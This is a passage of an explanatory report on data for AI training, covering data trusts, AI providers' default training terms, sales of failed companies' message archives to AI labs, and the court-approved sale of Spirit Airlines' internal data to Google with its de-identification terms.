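Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has gone further in asserting control. In 2018, volunteers reading Māori phrases recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, which Te Hiku used to build speech recognition. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them, decides who may use them, and expects the benefits to return to Māori people. It turned down an American company that wanted to buy access.

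The recordings are non-public, but people made them for these projects, so the speakers knew what they were giving and to whom. None of the projects holds emails or clinical notes written for other reasons. Te Hiku succeeded because it drew on an existing community that already trusted the broadcaster, whereas a billing firm's patients have no such community.

### What could defeat a trust

Funding may be the hardest problem. A trust has to pay for staff, lawyers and security whether or not any developer applies. If it depends on developers' fees, trustees who refuse too often will put it out of business, which undermines the loyalty that justified having trustees. Charging the same fee for every application, approved or not, would help. Public money would also help, and Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees should be publicly funded like doctors. Public funding looks like the only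 reliable source for trusts that serve patients, who are not customers and never asked for the service.

The proposal's supporters expected low participation. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that trusts would mostly help people who already understand data, and they consider enrolling everyone in a default trust that is easy to leave, as some countries do with pensions. The trust would then act for people who never chose it, much as NHS England did in Foresight. It would still be better than letting the hospital decide alone, provided that patients heard about it and leaving had a real effect.

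Trustees also cannot tell from a finished model what data it was trained on, and their duty of loyalty does not help them detect a breach. Membership tests are too weak on large models to show this reliably. The trust could, at extra cost, hire technical auditors, plant marked documents in the data, insist that training happen on computers it controls, or require a method such as FlexOlmo, which lets a contributor keep its part of a model separate.

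Finally, a developer can get data without dealing with a trust. If 5% of a hospital's patients join, the developer can do without their notes. Even if every patient joined, insurers and billing firms would still hold copies of much of the same information. Te Hiku faced this problem, since OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper partly on Māori speech gathered from the internet. Defenders of trusts answer that trustees could use members' rights against the other holders too. That would work only where such rights exist and trustees may exercise them, which Europe does not yet allow. Until it does, a trust has real bargaining power only if it controls most of the supply, or if the organisations holding the data have agreed to release nothing without its approval.

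### A request for hospital notes

In a hypothetical example, three English hospitals with 200,000 patients between them set up a data trust. The hospitals have signed an agreement not to release notes for AI training unless the trust's five trustees approve. So far 60,000 patients have joined the trust, and its founding document allows uses that improve patient care. A developer asks for all the hospitals' notes, about two million, to train a general-purpose model. It offers £600,000 and free use of the model for two years.

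The trustees start with the purpose. A general-purpose model might be used to write advertisements or screen job applicants, which the founding document doesn't allow, so they cannot approve the request at any price. They invite a narrower request, and the developer comes back with a tool that drafts the summary a patient takes home from hospital, which the document does allow.

Before they discuss it further, one trustee says that she sits on the board of a hospital that would get the tool free. Saving the hospital money is good, but as a trustee her loyalty is to the patients, so she leaves the room and the other four decide.

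The trustees then work out whose notes they can offer. They have no authority over the 140,000 patients who never joined, and 12,000 of the 60,000 who did join allowed only university research. That leaves 48,000 patients and, at ten notes each, 480,000 notes. Even with the trustees' approval, the hospitals remain responsible for the records and must still have a legal basis for the project under data protection and confidentiality law.

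The notes also mention other people, such as a patient's mother who drinks. She is not a beneficiary, and the trustees owe her no loyalty. The hospitals do owe her legal duties, so the trustees require them to remove relatives' details before training, although the trustees know that software will miss some.

Next they decide where the training will happen. The developer wants a copy of the notes, but the trustees refuse because they could never confirm that the developer had deleted it. Instead, they let the developer fine-tune the model inside the hospitals' secure environment, on notes with repeated passages removed. The weights may leave that environment only if they pass a test.

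In the test, an auditor gives the model the details found on an appointment letter and asks for the patient's notes. She does this for 1,000 patients whose notes were used in training and 1,000 whose notes were not. Suppose the model copies a passage of 30 tokens or more from the patient's own record for 40 people in the first group and five in the second. The five matches in the second group are probably stock phrases. The difference of 35 in 1,000 suggests that training exposed about 1,700 of the 48,000 patients.

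The trustees refuse to release the model's weights. They limit use of the tool inside the hospitals to doctors already treating the patient, because a clerk might otherwise use it to extract notes they have no permission to open. The developer may retrain the model with fewer passes over the notes, and the auditor will repeat the test on patients she has not used before.

The developer pays the fee whatever the result, so the trust gains nothing by passing a bad model. Splitting £600,000 equally would give each patient £12.50. The trustees instead spend it on the audit and on writing to members, and put the rest towards patient care. They also require the developer to keep the original model and to rebuild the tool every year without the notes of anyone who has left.

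The trustees publish their reasons. A patient who thinks they sold her notes too cheaply, or ignored the risk, can take them to court, where they would have to justify their decision. If the hospitals had made the same deal themselves, she would have had to show that they broke a specific legal duty to her.

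## Companies that license or sell their own records

In an ordinary company the managers decide alone whether to supply text to a developer, whereas the trustees in the hospital example could refuse on the patients' behalf. When managers sign up for an AI service, the provider receives whatever staff type or upload, and may train on it if the contract allows. Managers can also sell or license the company's archive, a trade that grew suddenly in 2025.

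### Default terms for AI services

Suppose the billing clerk pastes an email thread into a personal ChatGPT account to get help with a reply. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations in individual accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. Even if the clerk has opted out, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation if the clerk clicks thumbs-down on a draft. If the firm had given the clerk a business account, OpenAI would not train on the thread by default.

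ConductAtlas (2026), which uses software to collect and compare companies' terms, found similar defaults for individual users at Anthropic and Google. In the business terms they used in 2025, both companies promised not to train on customers' content without permission.

| Provider | Individual accounts | What the individual setting does not stop | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | Training on conversations the user rates | No training unless the customer opts in |
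| Anthropic | Trains unless the user opts out | Use of conversations flagged for safety review | No training without permission (2025 terms) |
| Google | Trains while Gemini saves the user's activity | Some uses to improve its products | No training without permission (2025 terms) |

Users can avoid OpenAI's exception by never rating an answer. They have less control over Anthropic's, because Anthropic decides what to flag, and a flagged conversation may well be one the user least wants kept. Google also has people read some saved conversations and tells users not to enter confidential information. The coding tool Cursor is stricter. It trains on users' content only with their explicit agreement, except for inputs flagged in security reviews.

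AI companies also differ in how long they keep data. In 2025 Anthropic began keeping individual users' conversations for up to five years if they allowed training, compared with 30 days if they refused. ConductAtlas reports that after 30 days OpenAI deletes the data that business customers send through its API, unless it needs to keep the data longer to comply with the law or prevent harm. OpenAI lets customers on its enterprise, healthcare and university plans choose how long it keeps their data.

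Makers of workplace software hold just as much text. Assembled, which sells software to customer-support teams, promises not to use one customer's data to train AI models for others. But it may share information as part of a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy, so a supplier's copy of a firm's archive could pass to another company even if the firm would never sell it. A software maker can also block a transfer its customer wants. In 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce, Figma and others had limited AI start-ups' access to customers' files even when the customers gave permission. Those companies were responding to a possible competitor, so their restrictions are poor evidence of concern for privacy.

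### Free use in exchange for data

In December 2024 OpenAI began giving free tokens to organisations that share their prompts and the model's answers. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* currently allows eligible customers up to a million free tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones, or a quarter of that in the lowest usage tiers. Customers who share data from their evaluations, which are tests of how well a model does their work, can run seven a week for free.

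Only an owner of the organisation's account can turn on sharing, and the organisation thereby confirms that it has the necessary permissions. OpenAI asks customers to leave out sensitive, confidential and proprietary information, and takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. The billing firm could hardly do this, because its prompts are mostly patients' debts and clinics' terms. Yet one owner who wants a smaller bill could accept the offer on a settings page without telling the clinics.

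### What "improving the service" allows

Many software contracts let the supplier use customer data to "improve", "build" or "enhance" its services. The law firm Venable's *Contracting for AI Model Training* warns that this wording can authorise model training. In 2024, Slack customers noticed that, under such wording, the company was using their data by default to train models that recommended channels and emoji. Slack said it did not train generative models on customer data. Workspace owners who objected had to opt out by email.

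Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, argues that AI companies can learn a great deal from business customers without training on their text. OpenAI has studied 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, sorted them by task and job title, and matched them with the organisations' financial results. Chavez runs a privacy software company that could gain customers from this concern, but the study is OpenAI's own. An AI company that knows which tasks insurers automate first can build a product for them without reproducing any of their text.

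Chavez adds that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its products. In its standard agreement dated May 2025, OpenAI promised not to use customer content to develop or improve its services without explicit agreement, and ConductAtlas found the promise still in place in July 2026. Both can be true if "customer content" excludes aggregated data such as a count of messages by job title, so that definition deserves a careful reading.

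A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard such promises are to check. Two mathematicians, one of them employed by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One of them posted their results on 7 September, saying that word of their progress had leaked, and OpenAI announced its own solution the next day. OpenAI at first could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. Two days later it said an internal review had found that the prompts could not have influenced its system, but nobody outside the company could test either statement.

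### What a careful customer negotiates

The billing firm should get the promise into its contract because, as the negotiation consultancy Redress Compliance (2026) points out, a policy page is not a contract term. The firm should also name training explicitly and decide whether the supplier may use de-identified text, which could still contain the clinic's discount. As a compromise, Venable suggests a private model, a copy that the supplier trains for this customer alone. The customer gets a better tool without exposing its text to outsiders, though it may pay extra.

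Several terms in OpenAI's 2025 agreement would be worth changing:

- The customer guarantees that it has every right and permission needed for what it uploads, and covers OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over it. If a clinic objected to the firm uploading its emails, the firm would pay.
- Each side's total liability is normally limited to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The limit covers breaches of confidentiality, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A firm paying $60,000 a year could recover no more than that after a leak affecting thousands of patients.
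- OpenAI deletes customer content within 30 days of the contract ending, but may keep content it considers abusive. The confidentiality clause is missing from the list of terms that continue afterwards, so the firm should add it.

The firm would also need a separate healthcare agreement before uploading any patient's details.

### Why an archive is worth buying

Terms like these keep most business text out of training, which helps explain why developers will pay for archives. They want records that show a job from start to finish. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. The support ticket records the complaint, and engineers discuss the cause on Slack. The fix arrives by email, and the company's code repository shows what the engineers changed.

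A developer can turn a company's records of a software task into an exercise for an agent. The ticket supplies the task, the Slack thread and files supply the simulated workplace, and a grader can compare the agent's answer with the final code change. Any one of these records alone would be much less useful. The variety and depth of the records also matter. Newsroom America reports that Nick Heiner, who leads this work at the data company Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that a rich set of Slack conversations from one company can be worth more than another company's messages, email and calendars combined.

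Many of these archives come from businesses that failed, and Landymore, in *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, asks whether an agent can learn to succeed from them. This probably matters little for most tasks, since a start-up can run out of customers even if its engineers fix login faults well. It matters more when an agent learns to plan budgets or sales strategy from the same archive.

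### From a closing company to a laboratory

SimpleClosure, an American start-up, handles the taxes, payroll and filings of companies that are shutting down. In April 2026 it launched Asset Hub, where its clients can sell their source code, messages, documents and other internal records. According to SimpleClosure's *Turn your startup assets into capital*, the founder fills in a form, then staff estimate what the material is worth and look for a buyer. A sale typically takes one or two weeks. Buyers can inspect samples before they commit.

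The buyer may be an AI laboratory or a data company that builds training environments and sells them. In the second case, the seller's staff may be three or four transactions away from the developer that trains a model on their messages.

Shanna Johnson used SimpleClosure to close cielo24, a transcription and captioning company, and sold thirteen years of its Slack messages, emails, project tickets and files. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, quoting Forbes, reports that cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Johnson had not known how the company would pay its bills, and the sale let her pay them. This is a good argument for allowing such sales, because a small company's unpaid creditors may be people who need the money.

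Most sales have been far smaller than cielo24's. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals in the year before the April launch, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. Landymore gives the total recovered as just over $1 million, or about $10,000 a deal. Newsroom America reported that by October Asset Hub had handled over 150 deals, and that 47% of SimpleClosure's deals included code or data. SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to start-ups by the end of 2026, which implies much larger sales than the early ones. Keelan Miskell, who closed a crypto start-up, received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for its workspace data.

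Buyers also approach companies that are doing well. Warmly, a start-up that makes AI agents, announced at the end of June 2026 that HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, sent Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, an offer of up to $300,000. According to 财联社, Mercor wanted Warmly's Slack chats, code records, project plans, files and transcripts of staff meetings. Mercor and other data companies wrote several more times, and Greenwald refused them all.

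Protege, which helps companies judge whether their data is fit to sell, handled at least $100 million of data deals in the year to August 2026, up from about $30 million by the same point in 2025. These figures are the value of the deals, so Protege's own income was lower.

The largest prices appear in sales pitches. *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes emails offering companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, with one mention of $2 million. The pitches also claimed that laboratories were spending more than $45 billion on private data, which looks inflated. *Who should de-identify company data before it's sold to an AI lab* (Benami, 2026) puts reported spending on human-generated data at roughly $1 billion a year for each frontier laboratory, and at that rate even ten laboratories would spend less than a quarter of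 the claimed sum. A company should treat a fee quoted in a cold email as an opening offer and ask what it must promise in return.

Interest is spreading from staff messages to customers' records. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX had discussed buying such records from defunct start-ups to train its model, Grok.

### Who agreed to the sale

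SimpleClosure's work for cielo24 included arranging investors' consents. Former employees have no comparable say. Newsroom America reports that the money from these sales usually goes to senior creditors and investors. It quotes the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa, who thinks employers should obtain workers' express consent but notes that no federal law bans selling without it.

Employers argue that they can license or sell these records because they own the accounts and, usually, the copyright in what staff write for work. But a handbook that lets managers search inboxes does not give staff notice that the company may sell the contents to outsiders. According to Benami, such archives contain medical leave requests, salaries, applications from people the company never hired, and private messages about someone's divorce. Staff often have no other practical way to reach the colleague or manager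 they are writing to.

European law gives this expectation more weight. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect a worker whose employer monitored his messages, partly because the employer had not properly told him how extensive the monitoring would be. A company that sells its workers' messages would presumably owe them at least as much notice.

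Asking staff for consent would often be easy. A start-up with 40 employees has all their addresses and could write to them in an afternoon, then exclude the mailboxes of anyone who refused. Clients, job applicants and patients whose words appear in other people's messages would be harder to trace.

### Duties that outlast the company

A company that sells its archive is still bound by its promises to clients. If the billing firm agreed to keep a clinic's discount confidential, it breaches that agreement by giving the figure to a data company without permission. Under American health privacy law, the firm also generally could not sell identifiable patient information without the patients' authorisation, and it could de-identify the records for its own purposes only if its contract with the clinic allowed that. Regulators have also acted against companies that broke their privacy promises.

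These duties are harder to enforce once the company has closed. Delaware, where many American start-ups are incorporated, allows lawsuits against a dissolved corporation for three years, but its money may already have gone to creditors and investors. In principle a clinic could sue the buyer instead. Under American trade secret law, a company can be liable for acquiring a secret if it knows, or has reason to know, that the seller had a duty to protect it. A laboratory that buys a billing firm's correspondence with its clients has good reason to suspect such a duty. The attorney Greg Ewing, quoted by Newsroom America, calls such data "legally radioactive".

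The clinic would still have to find out about the sale. When Google bought Spirit Airlines' archive, the flight attendants' union could object in the bankruptcy proceedings, but there is no such hearing when a company winds up privately.

### Removing personal details

SimpleClosure assures sellers that it removes personal data and credentials before transferring anything. Its *For data asset buyers* gives names, addresses and phone numbers as examples of personal data. In April its chief executive, Dori Yona, told Forbes that parts of Asset Hub were still in beta because removing this information was difficult and the company wanted the process to be "rock solid". SimpleClosure had sold cielo24's archive by then.

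Deleting names from a company's records is easier than making its employees unidentifiable. Benami points out that one employee can appear under a name, a nickname, an email alias and a staff number, and that a good process replaces all of them with the same invented person. Otherwise the archive either exposes the employee or becomes incoherent as training data for an agent. Even after a perfect replacement, the remaining facts can identify people. In a company of twelve, everyone who worked there could identify "the head of finance" who took medical leave in March.

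SimpleClosure does not give sellers or buyers an error rate or name an outside auditor. Benami thinks a broker is badly placed to de-identify records, because it pays for the work and earns its money when the sale closes. He works for Tonic.ai, which sells de-identification, and admits that readers should discount his preference for an independent firm, but the broker's conflict of interest is real. Bobby Samuels, who runs Protege, has warned that if anonymisation goes wrong, buyers could observe individuals' activities and a model could repeat them.

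An independent test would be cheap compared with the prices in the brokers' emails. An auditor could read a random sample of messages after the removal and count the names that remain. The sample would have to be large, because even if the auditor found no names in 1,000 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 30,000 messages in an archive of ten million. The auditor should also give a former employee part of the cleaned archive and ask how many colleagues they can recognise, because software that searches for names would miss people who can be identified by their jobs.

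### Mercor and the risk in the middle

A broker usually has to hold the original files before it can remove personal details from them. A data company that serves several laboratories may hold material from hundreds of sources, which makes it a better target for attackers than any one of its suppliers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Mercor supplied OpenAI, Nvidia and other technology companies with data prepared by a network of more than 300,000 experts.

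In spring 2026 Mercor confirmed a security incident and linked it to malicious code that attackers had planted in LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A hacking group claimed to have stolen a large quantity of Mercor's data, but Mercor at first declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' information. Mercor made its offer to Warmly months later, so the incident is evidence about the security of a company that now seeks archives but does not show that any purchased archive leaked.

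The attackers were to blame for the malicious code, but Mercor had chosen to run the program on its own systems and remained responsible for the records it kept there. A seller can reduce the same risk by having personal details removed on its own computers, so the broker never receives the originals. If that is impractical, the contract should require the broker to delete the originals after the sale and everyone who later receives the data to report a breach.

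American breach laws generally require a company that holds data for someone else to alert the owner after a breach, and the owner then tells the people affected. A start-up that licensed its archive and dissolved may still be the legal owner, with no staff to receive the alert. Before it closes, it should name a person to receive such notices and give that person an up-to-date list of former employees and clients.

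## Spirit Airlines' archive and Google

Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, sold its archive through a bankruptcy court, so the price, the draft contract and an inventory of the files are public. Google agreed to pay $10 million for about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams records and much of the airline's other internal data. The flight attendants' union won changes to the terms, and a judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026.

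### From the last flight to the auction

Spirit filed for bankruptcy for the second time in August 2025, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. The reorganisation failed, and Spirit cancelled all its flights on 2 May 2026. About 17,000 people lost their jobs. Three days later Judge Sean Lane, in New York, allowed the company to wind down and sell its assets to pay creditors (Yamat, 2026, *Spirit Airlines has stopped flying. Here's what happens next*). In June he approved the rules for auctioning the assets.

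Willing (2026), in *Google's Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*, uses a court filing by Spirit's investment banker, Dylan Friesner, to describe the data auction on 14 August. Google opened at $5 million. Mercor, the supplier of training data that had also approached Warmly, offered about the same if an outside firm removed personal details first, or $7 million if Mercor could remove them itself. Mercor eventually matched Google's $10 million bid, but only if it could do the removal. Spirit had warned the bidders that an acceptable removal process might decide the outcome, and it chose Google. Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million, with an outside firm doing the removal.

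Mercor was willing to pay a third more for the raw files, perhaps because it expected its own tools to damage the data less. But the deal would have given the unredacted mailboxes of Spirit's staff to a company that had confirmed a security incident that spring. Spirit deserves some credit for turning the offer down.

Spirit filed notice of the result at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday. A former baggage handler who wanted to object would have had one weekend to learn of the sale, find the inventory and write to a court in New York.

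### What the archive held

According to PPC Land (2026), the inventory includes emails dating back to 2018 from 80,000 accounts, nearly 38 million stored files, 667,563 requests to the IT department, and 516 code repositories containing programmers' comments on each other's work. It also includes maintenance records, crew rosters, litigation files, and successive drafts of contracts and presentations to the board.

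The personnel system covered 175,658 employees, with records from as early as August 1986. The inventory also listed 3.4 million payroll records, 148,018 tax forms, a million time-card entries, training records and recruiting documents.

AI developers want this material for the same reason they want a failed start-up's Slack messages. Spirit's archive also contained more than seven billion observations of competitors' fares, which help show how an airline sets prices. Google paid $10 million, which is less than two cents per message, or $57 per employee, if the rest of the archive was worth nothing. The money goes to Spirit's creditors. The flight attendants' union said in August that its members were still waiting for accrued holiday and sick pay.

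### Whether Google gets passengers' bookings

Reports differ on whether the sale included personal information. *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training* (Broderick, 2026) and CNN's *Google is buying all of Spirit Airlines' data to feed its AI models*, published in August, both list booking and frequent flyer information in the sale. But Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) cites Friesner's statement that the data contained no personally identifiable information.

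The August inventory explains most of the conflict. It listed about 190 million passenger name records (the industry's term for bookings), refunds and vouchers as part of the sale. It listed 97.5 million customer profiles, the 50.2 million members of Spirit's loyalty programme, and recordings of customers' calls as excluded. Frequent flyer information was therefore outside the sale from the start, and the reports that include it appear to be wrong. Bookings were in the sale, but only after an outside firm had de-identified them.

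The November agreement excludes Spirit's customer list and personal data, according to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) reports that Google still gets revenue data, the category that contained the bookings. No account of the final exclusions mentions bookings. Based on the August inventory and the reported changes to it, Google will most likely receive routes, dates and fares without names, but only the inventory attached to the judge's order could confirm this.

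### A sale free of other claims

Under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company in Chapter 11 needs a judge's permission, after notice and a hearing, to sell assets outside its ordinary business. If the sale meets one of several conditions, the buyer can take the property free of other people's interests in it. A bank with a mortgage on a hangar, for instance, loses the mortgage and gets a claim on the sale money instead. Buyers pay more for property free of old claims, which helps the creditors as a group.

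Courts have applied this rule to much more than mortgages. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that American Airlines, which had bought the assets of TWA, another failed airline, did not have to honor travel vouchers that TWA's flight attendants had won in a sex discrimination case. A Spirit employee who argued that the airline had promised to keep her file confidential would probably lose against Google too. She could file a claim against what remains of Spirit, alongside its other creditors. Google must still obey privacy law in what it does with the data after the sale.

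Customers have had some extra protection since 2005. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for trying to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Congress responded with a rule for companies whose privacy policy, on the day they file for bankruptcy, forbids passing customers' personal information to outsiders. Such a company may sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a judge approves the sale after a consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to review it and nobody has shown that it would break another law.

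Section 332 of the Code governs the ombudsman, an independent person who tells the judge what consumers could lose or gain and which alternatives would do less harm. The ombudsman only advises, so the judge can approve a sale the ombudsman opposes.

These rules do not cover employee records because the Code protects only information that individuals give a company to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use. That includes the details someone provides to book a holiday flight, but not the bank details a flight attendant gives the airline so that it can pay her, or the emails a mechanic writes on the company's server over ten years. The rules also depend on a published privacy policy, and few employers publish one that promises staff never to transfer their records.

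*Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Patterson Belknap, argues that the Bankruptcy Code's privacy protections have gaps, particularly for employee information. The gap for employee information mattered little in 2005, when customer lists were worth money but an airline's old email was mostly a storage cost.

### The de-identification clause

Under the August agreement, the sale included no personal data except data that had first been de-identified. The privacy protection therefore depended on who did the de-identification and to what standard.

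Spirit had to send the files to an outside firm that Google had either designated or accepted. Google would pay the firm, on top of the $10 million, and could comment on its methods. The firm then had to certify the result to Google's reasonable satisfaction. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* calls this standard commercial drafting but questions whether it amounts to an independent audit. That assessment is fair. Identifiable records would expose Google to lawsuits, so it had good reason to want careful work. But it also wanted records detailed enough to train on, and the firm would have known that Google was paying.

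For most of the archive, the firm had to meet the standard in California's consumer privacy law, whether or not that law applied. Under that standard, no one should reasonably be able to link the data to a particular person or use it to infer something about them, but there is no list of details to remove. For health information, the agreement used the federal health privacy rule, which offers two methods. A qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the holder can delete eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and any date about the person more exact than the year. Deleting those identifiers would remove the dates from a crew roster, which the firm could decide to keep under the California standard.

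The flight attendants' union objected that the deal's privacy design was "consumer-facing" while its contents were "disproportionately employee-facing" (quoted in Hong 2026, *'Adding insult to injury'*). The union is right about the drafting, but perhaps less so about the effect. Since 2023, California's law has treated employees who live in the state as consumers, so a firm applying that standard could hardly ignore staff altogether. Still, a flight attendant in Florida should not have to depend on a court reading "consumer" to include employees.

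Google also promised not to intentionally link the data to any person or household. It could pass the data on to anyone who made the same promise by contract. PPC Land found no limit on how many times the data could be passed on, and no duty to disclose who received it.

One more condition worked against all of this, because the firm had to remove identities "while preserving referential integrity across the data set". In a database, referential integrity means that when one table refers to a row in another, the reference leads to the right row. If the firm replaces a flight attendant's name with "Crew 4471" throughout her rosters, IT requests and Teams messages, the references still work, and anyone can collect everything the archive holds about her without knowing who she is.

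Google had a legitimate reason to want those links between tables, since an archive without them makes poor training data for agents. But the links also mean that identifying someone in one table identifies them in all the others.

### Finding one flight attendant

An example with invented figures shows how few details can single out one person. Suppose 460 crew work from one base and 2% of them are absent on any given day. A former colleague remembers that a flight attendant missed work on 3 March and 19 June. About nine people were absent on 3 March. If absences are independent, each of the other 459 crew had a 0.04% chance (2% of 2%) of being absent on both days, so the expected number of other people who match is 459 × 0.0004, or about 0.18.

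The flight attendant's code will match, and there is an 83% chance that no other code does. The colleague can then use that code to find her messages. A third date would make a false match very unlikely.

Real absences are not independent, because flu and holidays put many people off work at once, and two dates from the same illness are little more informative than one. The colleague's memory could also be wrong. Other clues are stronger than absences. Spirit's Airbuses carried six or seven crew, so a photograph posted from one flight narrows the airline's staff to those few people. A second photograph by the same person, taken with a different crew, will usually leave only one candidate.

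The colleague would need access to the data, which Google has to keep confidential. The realistic danger is therefore a thief, a careless recipient or someone inside Google, and the calculation shows how much work the missing names would make for that person.

The de-identification firm could reduce the risk without making the archive useless. It could give each person a new code for every IT request or email thread, which would keep the steps of one job together without linking records across a person's career. It could also use separate codes for personnel records and messages. Blurring the dates would help protect records of absences but would do much less for records of flights, because anyone can look up when a flight ran. The Next Web infers that one pseudonym would follow a person across email, support tickets and payroll, but the agreement does not go that far. Its clause requires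 links to survive without specifying which, so the firm had some room to reduce the risk.

### The objection and the settlement

Just before the hearing due on 19 August, The Next Web predicted that almost nobody could still object, because the deadline had passed. The flight attendants' union, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, had already objected, and the hearing moved to September and later to November.

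The union asked the court to exclude flight attendants' information from the sale. It did not try to stop the sale itself, and said it did not want to prevent Spirit from making money from its data. The union also argued that removing names would not be enough, because a disciplinary dispute can be confidential even when nobody is named in it.

An ombudsman who reviewed the sale on consumers' behalf filed a report in early October. It credited Spirit and Google with "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*. The ombudsman recommended approving the sale with the personal information of 97 million customers left out, Shepardson (2026) reported in *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*. That month, 121 members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative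 Steven Horsford, raised concerns about the emails, Teams messages and other employee records.

Google, Spirit and the unions settled on 9 November. On 17 November the flight attendants' union told the court that its withdrawal depended on the final order substantially matching the settlement. Judge Lane approved the sale that day and found that the procedures for preparing the data complied with privacy law (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

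| Term | August agreement | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel files | Included after de-identification | No medical files, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records, performance reviews, payroll, grievances or identity documents |
| Check on the de-identification | Google had to be reasonably satisfied | An assessor chosen in consultation with the unions reviews the risk to staff and passengers before the firm can certify the data |
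| Re-identification | Google would not intentionally link data to a person | Google may not knowingly identify anyone, or try to |
| Handling | Google could pass the data to anyone making the same promise | Google must keep the data confidential and process it in a secure environment |
| Links between records | Preserved | Preserved among the remaining records |

The exclusions are the largest gain. They remove the most sensitive files, so nobody has to trust software to clean them, and leaving out payroll means one fewer table in which Crew 4471 can appear. The assessor also matters, because Google is no longer the only judge of whether the work is good enough. The ban on re-identification mostly repeats what Google had promised in August, though several reports present it as a concession.

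Sara Nelson, the union's president, argued that without a union nobody would have spoken for the workers, and she now wants similar protections in contracts with other airlines. Contracts are a sensible place for them, because a clause could list the records an employer may never sell, and the union could raise it before an auction, while bidders are still deciding what to ask for. Staff at most start-ups that sell their archives have no union to negotiate such a clause.

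### What the settlement leaves open

The settlement excludes certain types of file, such as pilots' medical files, but the files Google will get can also contain sensitive information. In the Teams records, for example, a pilot may have told a scheduler about chemotherapy. The de-identification firm has to find such messages among some 600 million. If it left an identifying detail in one of every 10,000 messages, a hypothetical but not careless rate, about 60,000 messages with such details would reach Google.

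The messages also involve people who were never employees, including suppliers, job applicants, and passengers who wrote to a member of staff instead of the call centre. The August inventory listed 97,603 vendors, along with drafts of commercial contracts. A supplier whose discount appears in one of those drafts had no ombudsman and would have had to read the court's docket over the same weekend as everyone else.

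Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that each time someone copies, licenses or breaches such a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect the pieces. His company sells protection against this, but UK Biobank's experience with old downloads supports him. A secure environment at Google is better than hundreds of copies, but it still depends on Google's staff following the rules.

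The reported terms cover the records but do not mention the models Google trains on them. The assessor reviews the data before training starts, so if the firm misses a name, the review cannot show whether a model has memorised it. It would have been reasonable to demand an extraction test on the finished models, with the results going to the unions.

Passengers' details may still go to another buyer. The August agreement let Spirit sell its customer list, including each traveller's yearly spending, to hospitality and travel companies, and Friesner told the court that Spirit was marketing the list separately. Passengers are better protected than the staff because the Code's rules on customers' personal information were written for this kind of sale.

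### Google and the anonymity of search data

Google maintained throughout that it had no interest in personal information. It told Reuters that Spirit would exclude such information completely, or an independent third party would de-identify it before Google received anything. Both parts of that statement were broadly true of the August agreement, though the third party may not count as independent, since Google approved and paid it.

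Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer who chairs the board of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry body, saw a contradiction. Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals in two competition cases, and Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, said Google's argument in those cases amounts to saying it is "all but impossible to truly anonymize data". In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to give competitors some of its records of searches and clicks, and in July 2026 the European Commission required it to share anonymised search data.

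Google could fairly answer that search data would go to companies it cannot supervise, whereas Spirit's archive will stay in one secure environment under an agreement that forbids identifying people. That is a good argument that abuse of Spirit's archive is less likely, but it is not evidence that the records are anonymous, and the August agreement relied on their anonymity.

The Commission found that Google's first offer to its rivals would have removed between 90 and 100% of unique search queries. Unusual searches can identify people, so deleting them protects privacy. The same method would delete most of an email archive, because almost every sentence longer than a few words is unique. Either Google's offer deleted far more than privacy required, or Google is accepting a risk with Spirit's staff that it would not accept with its own users.

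### 23andMe and Character.AI

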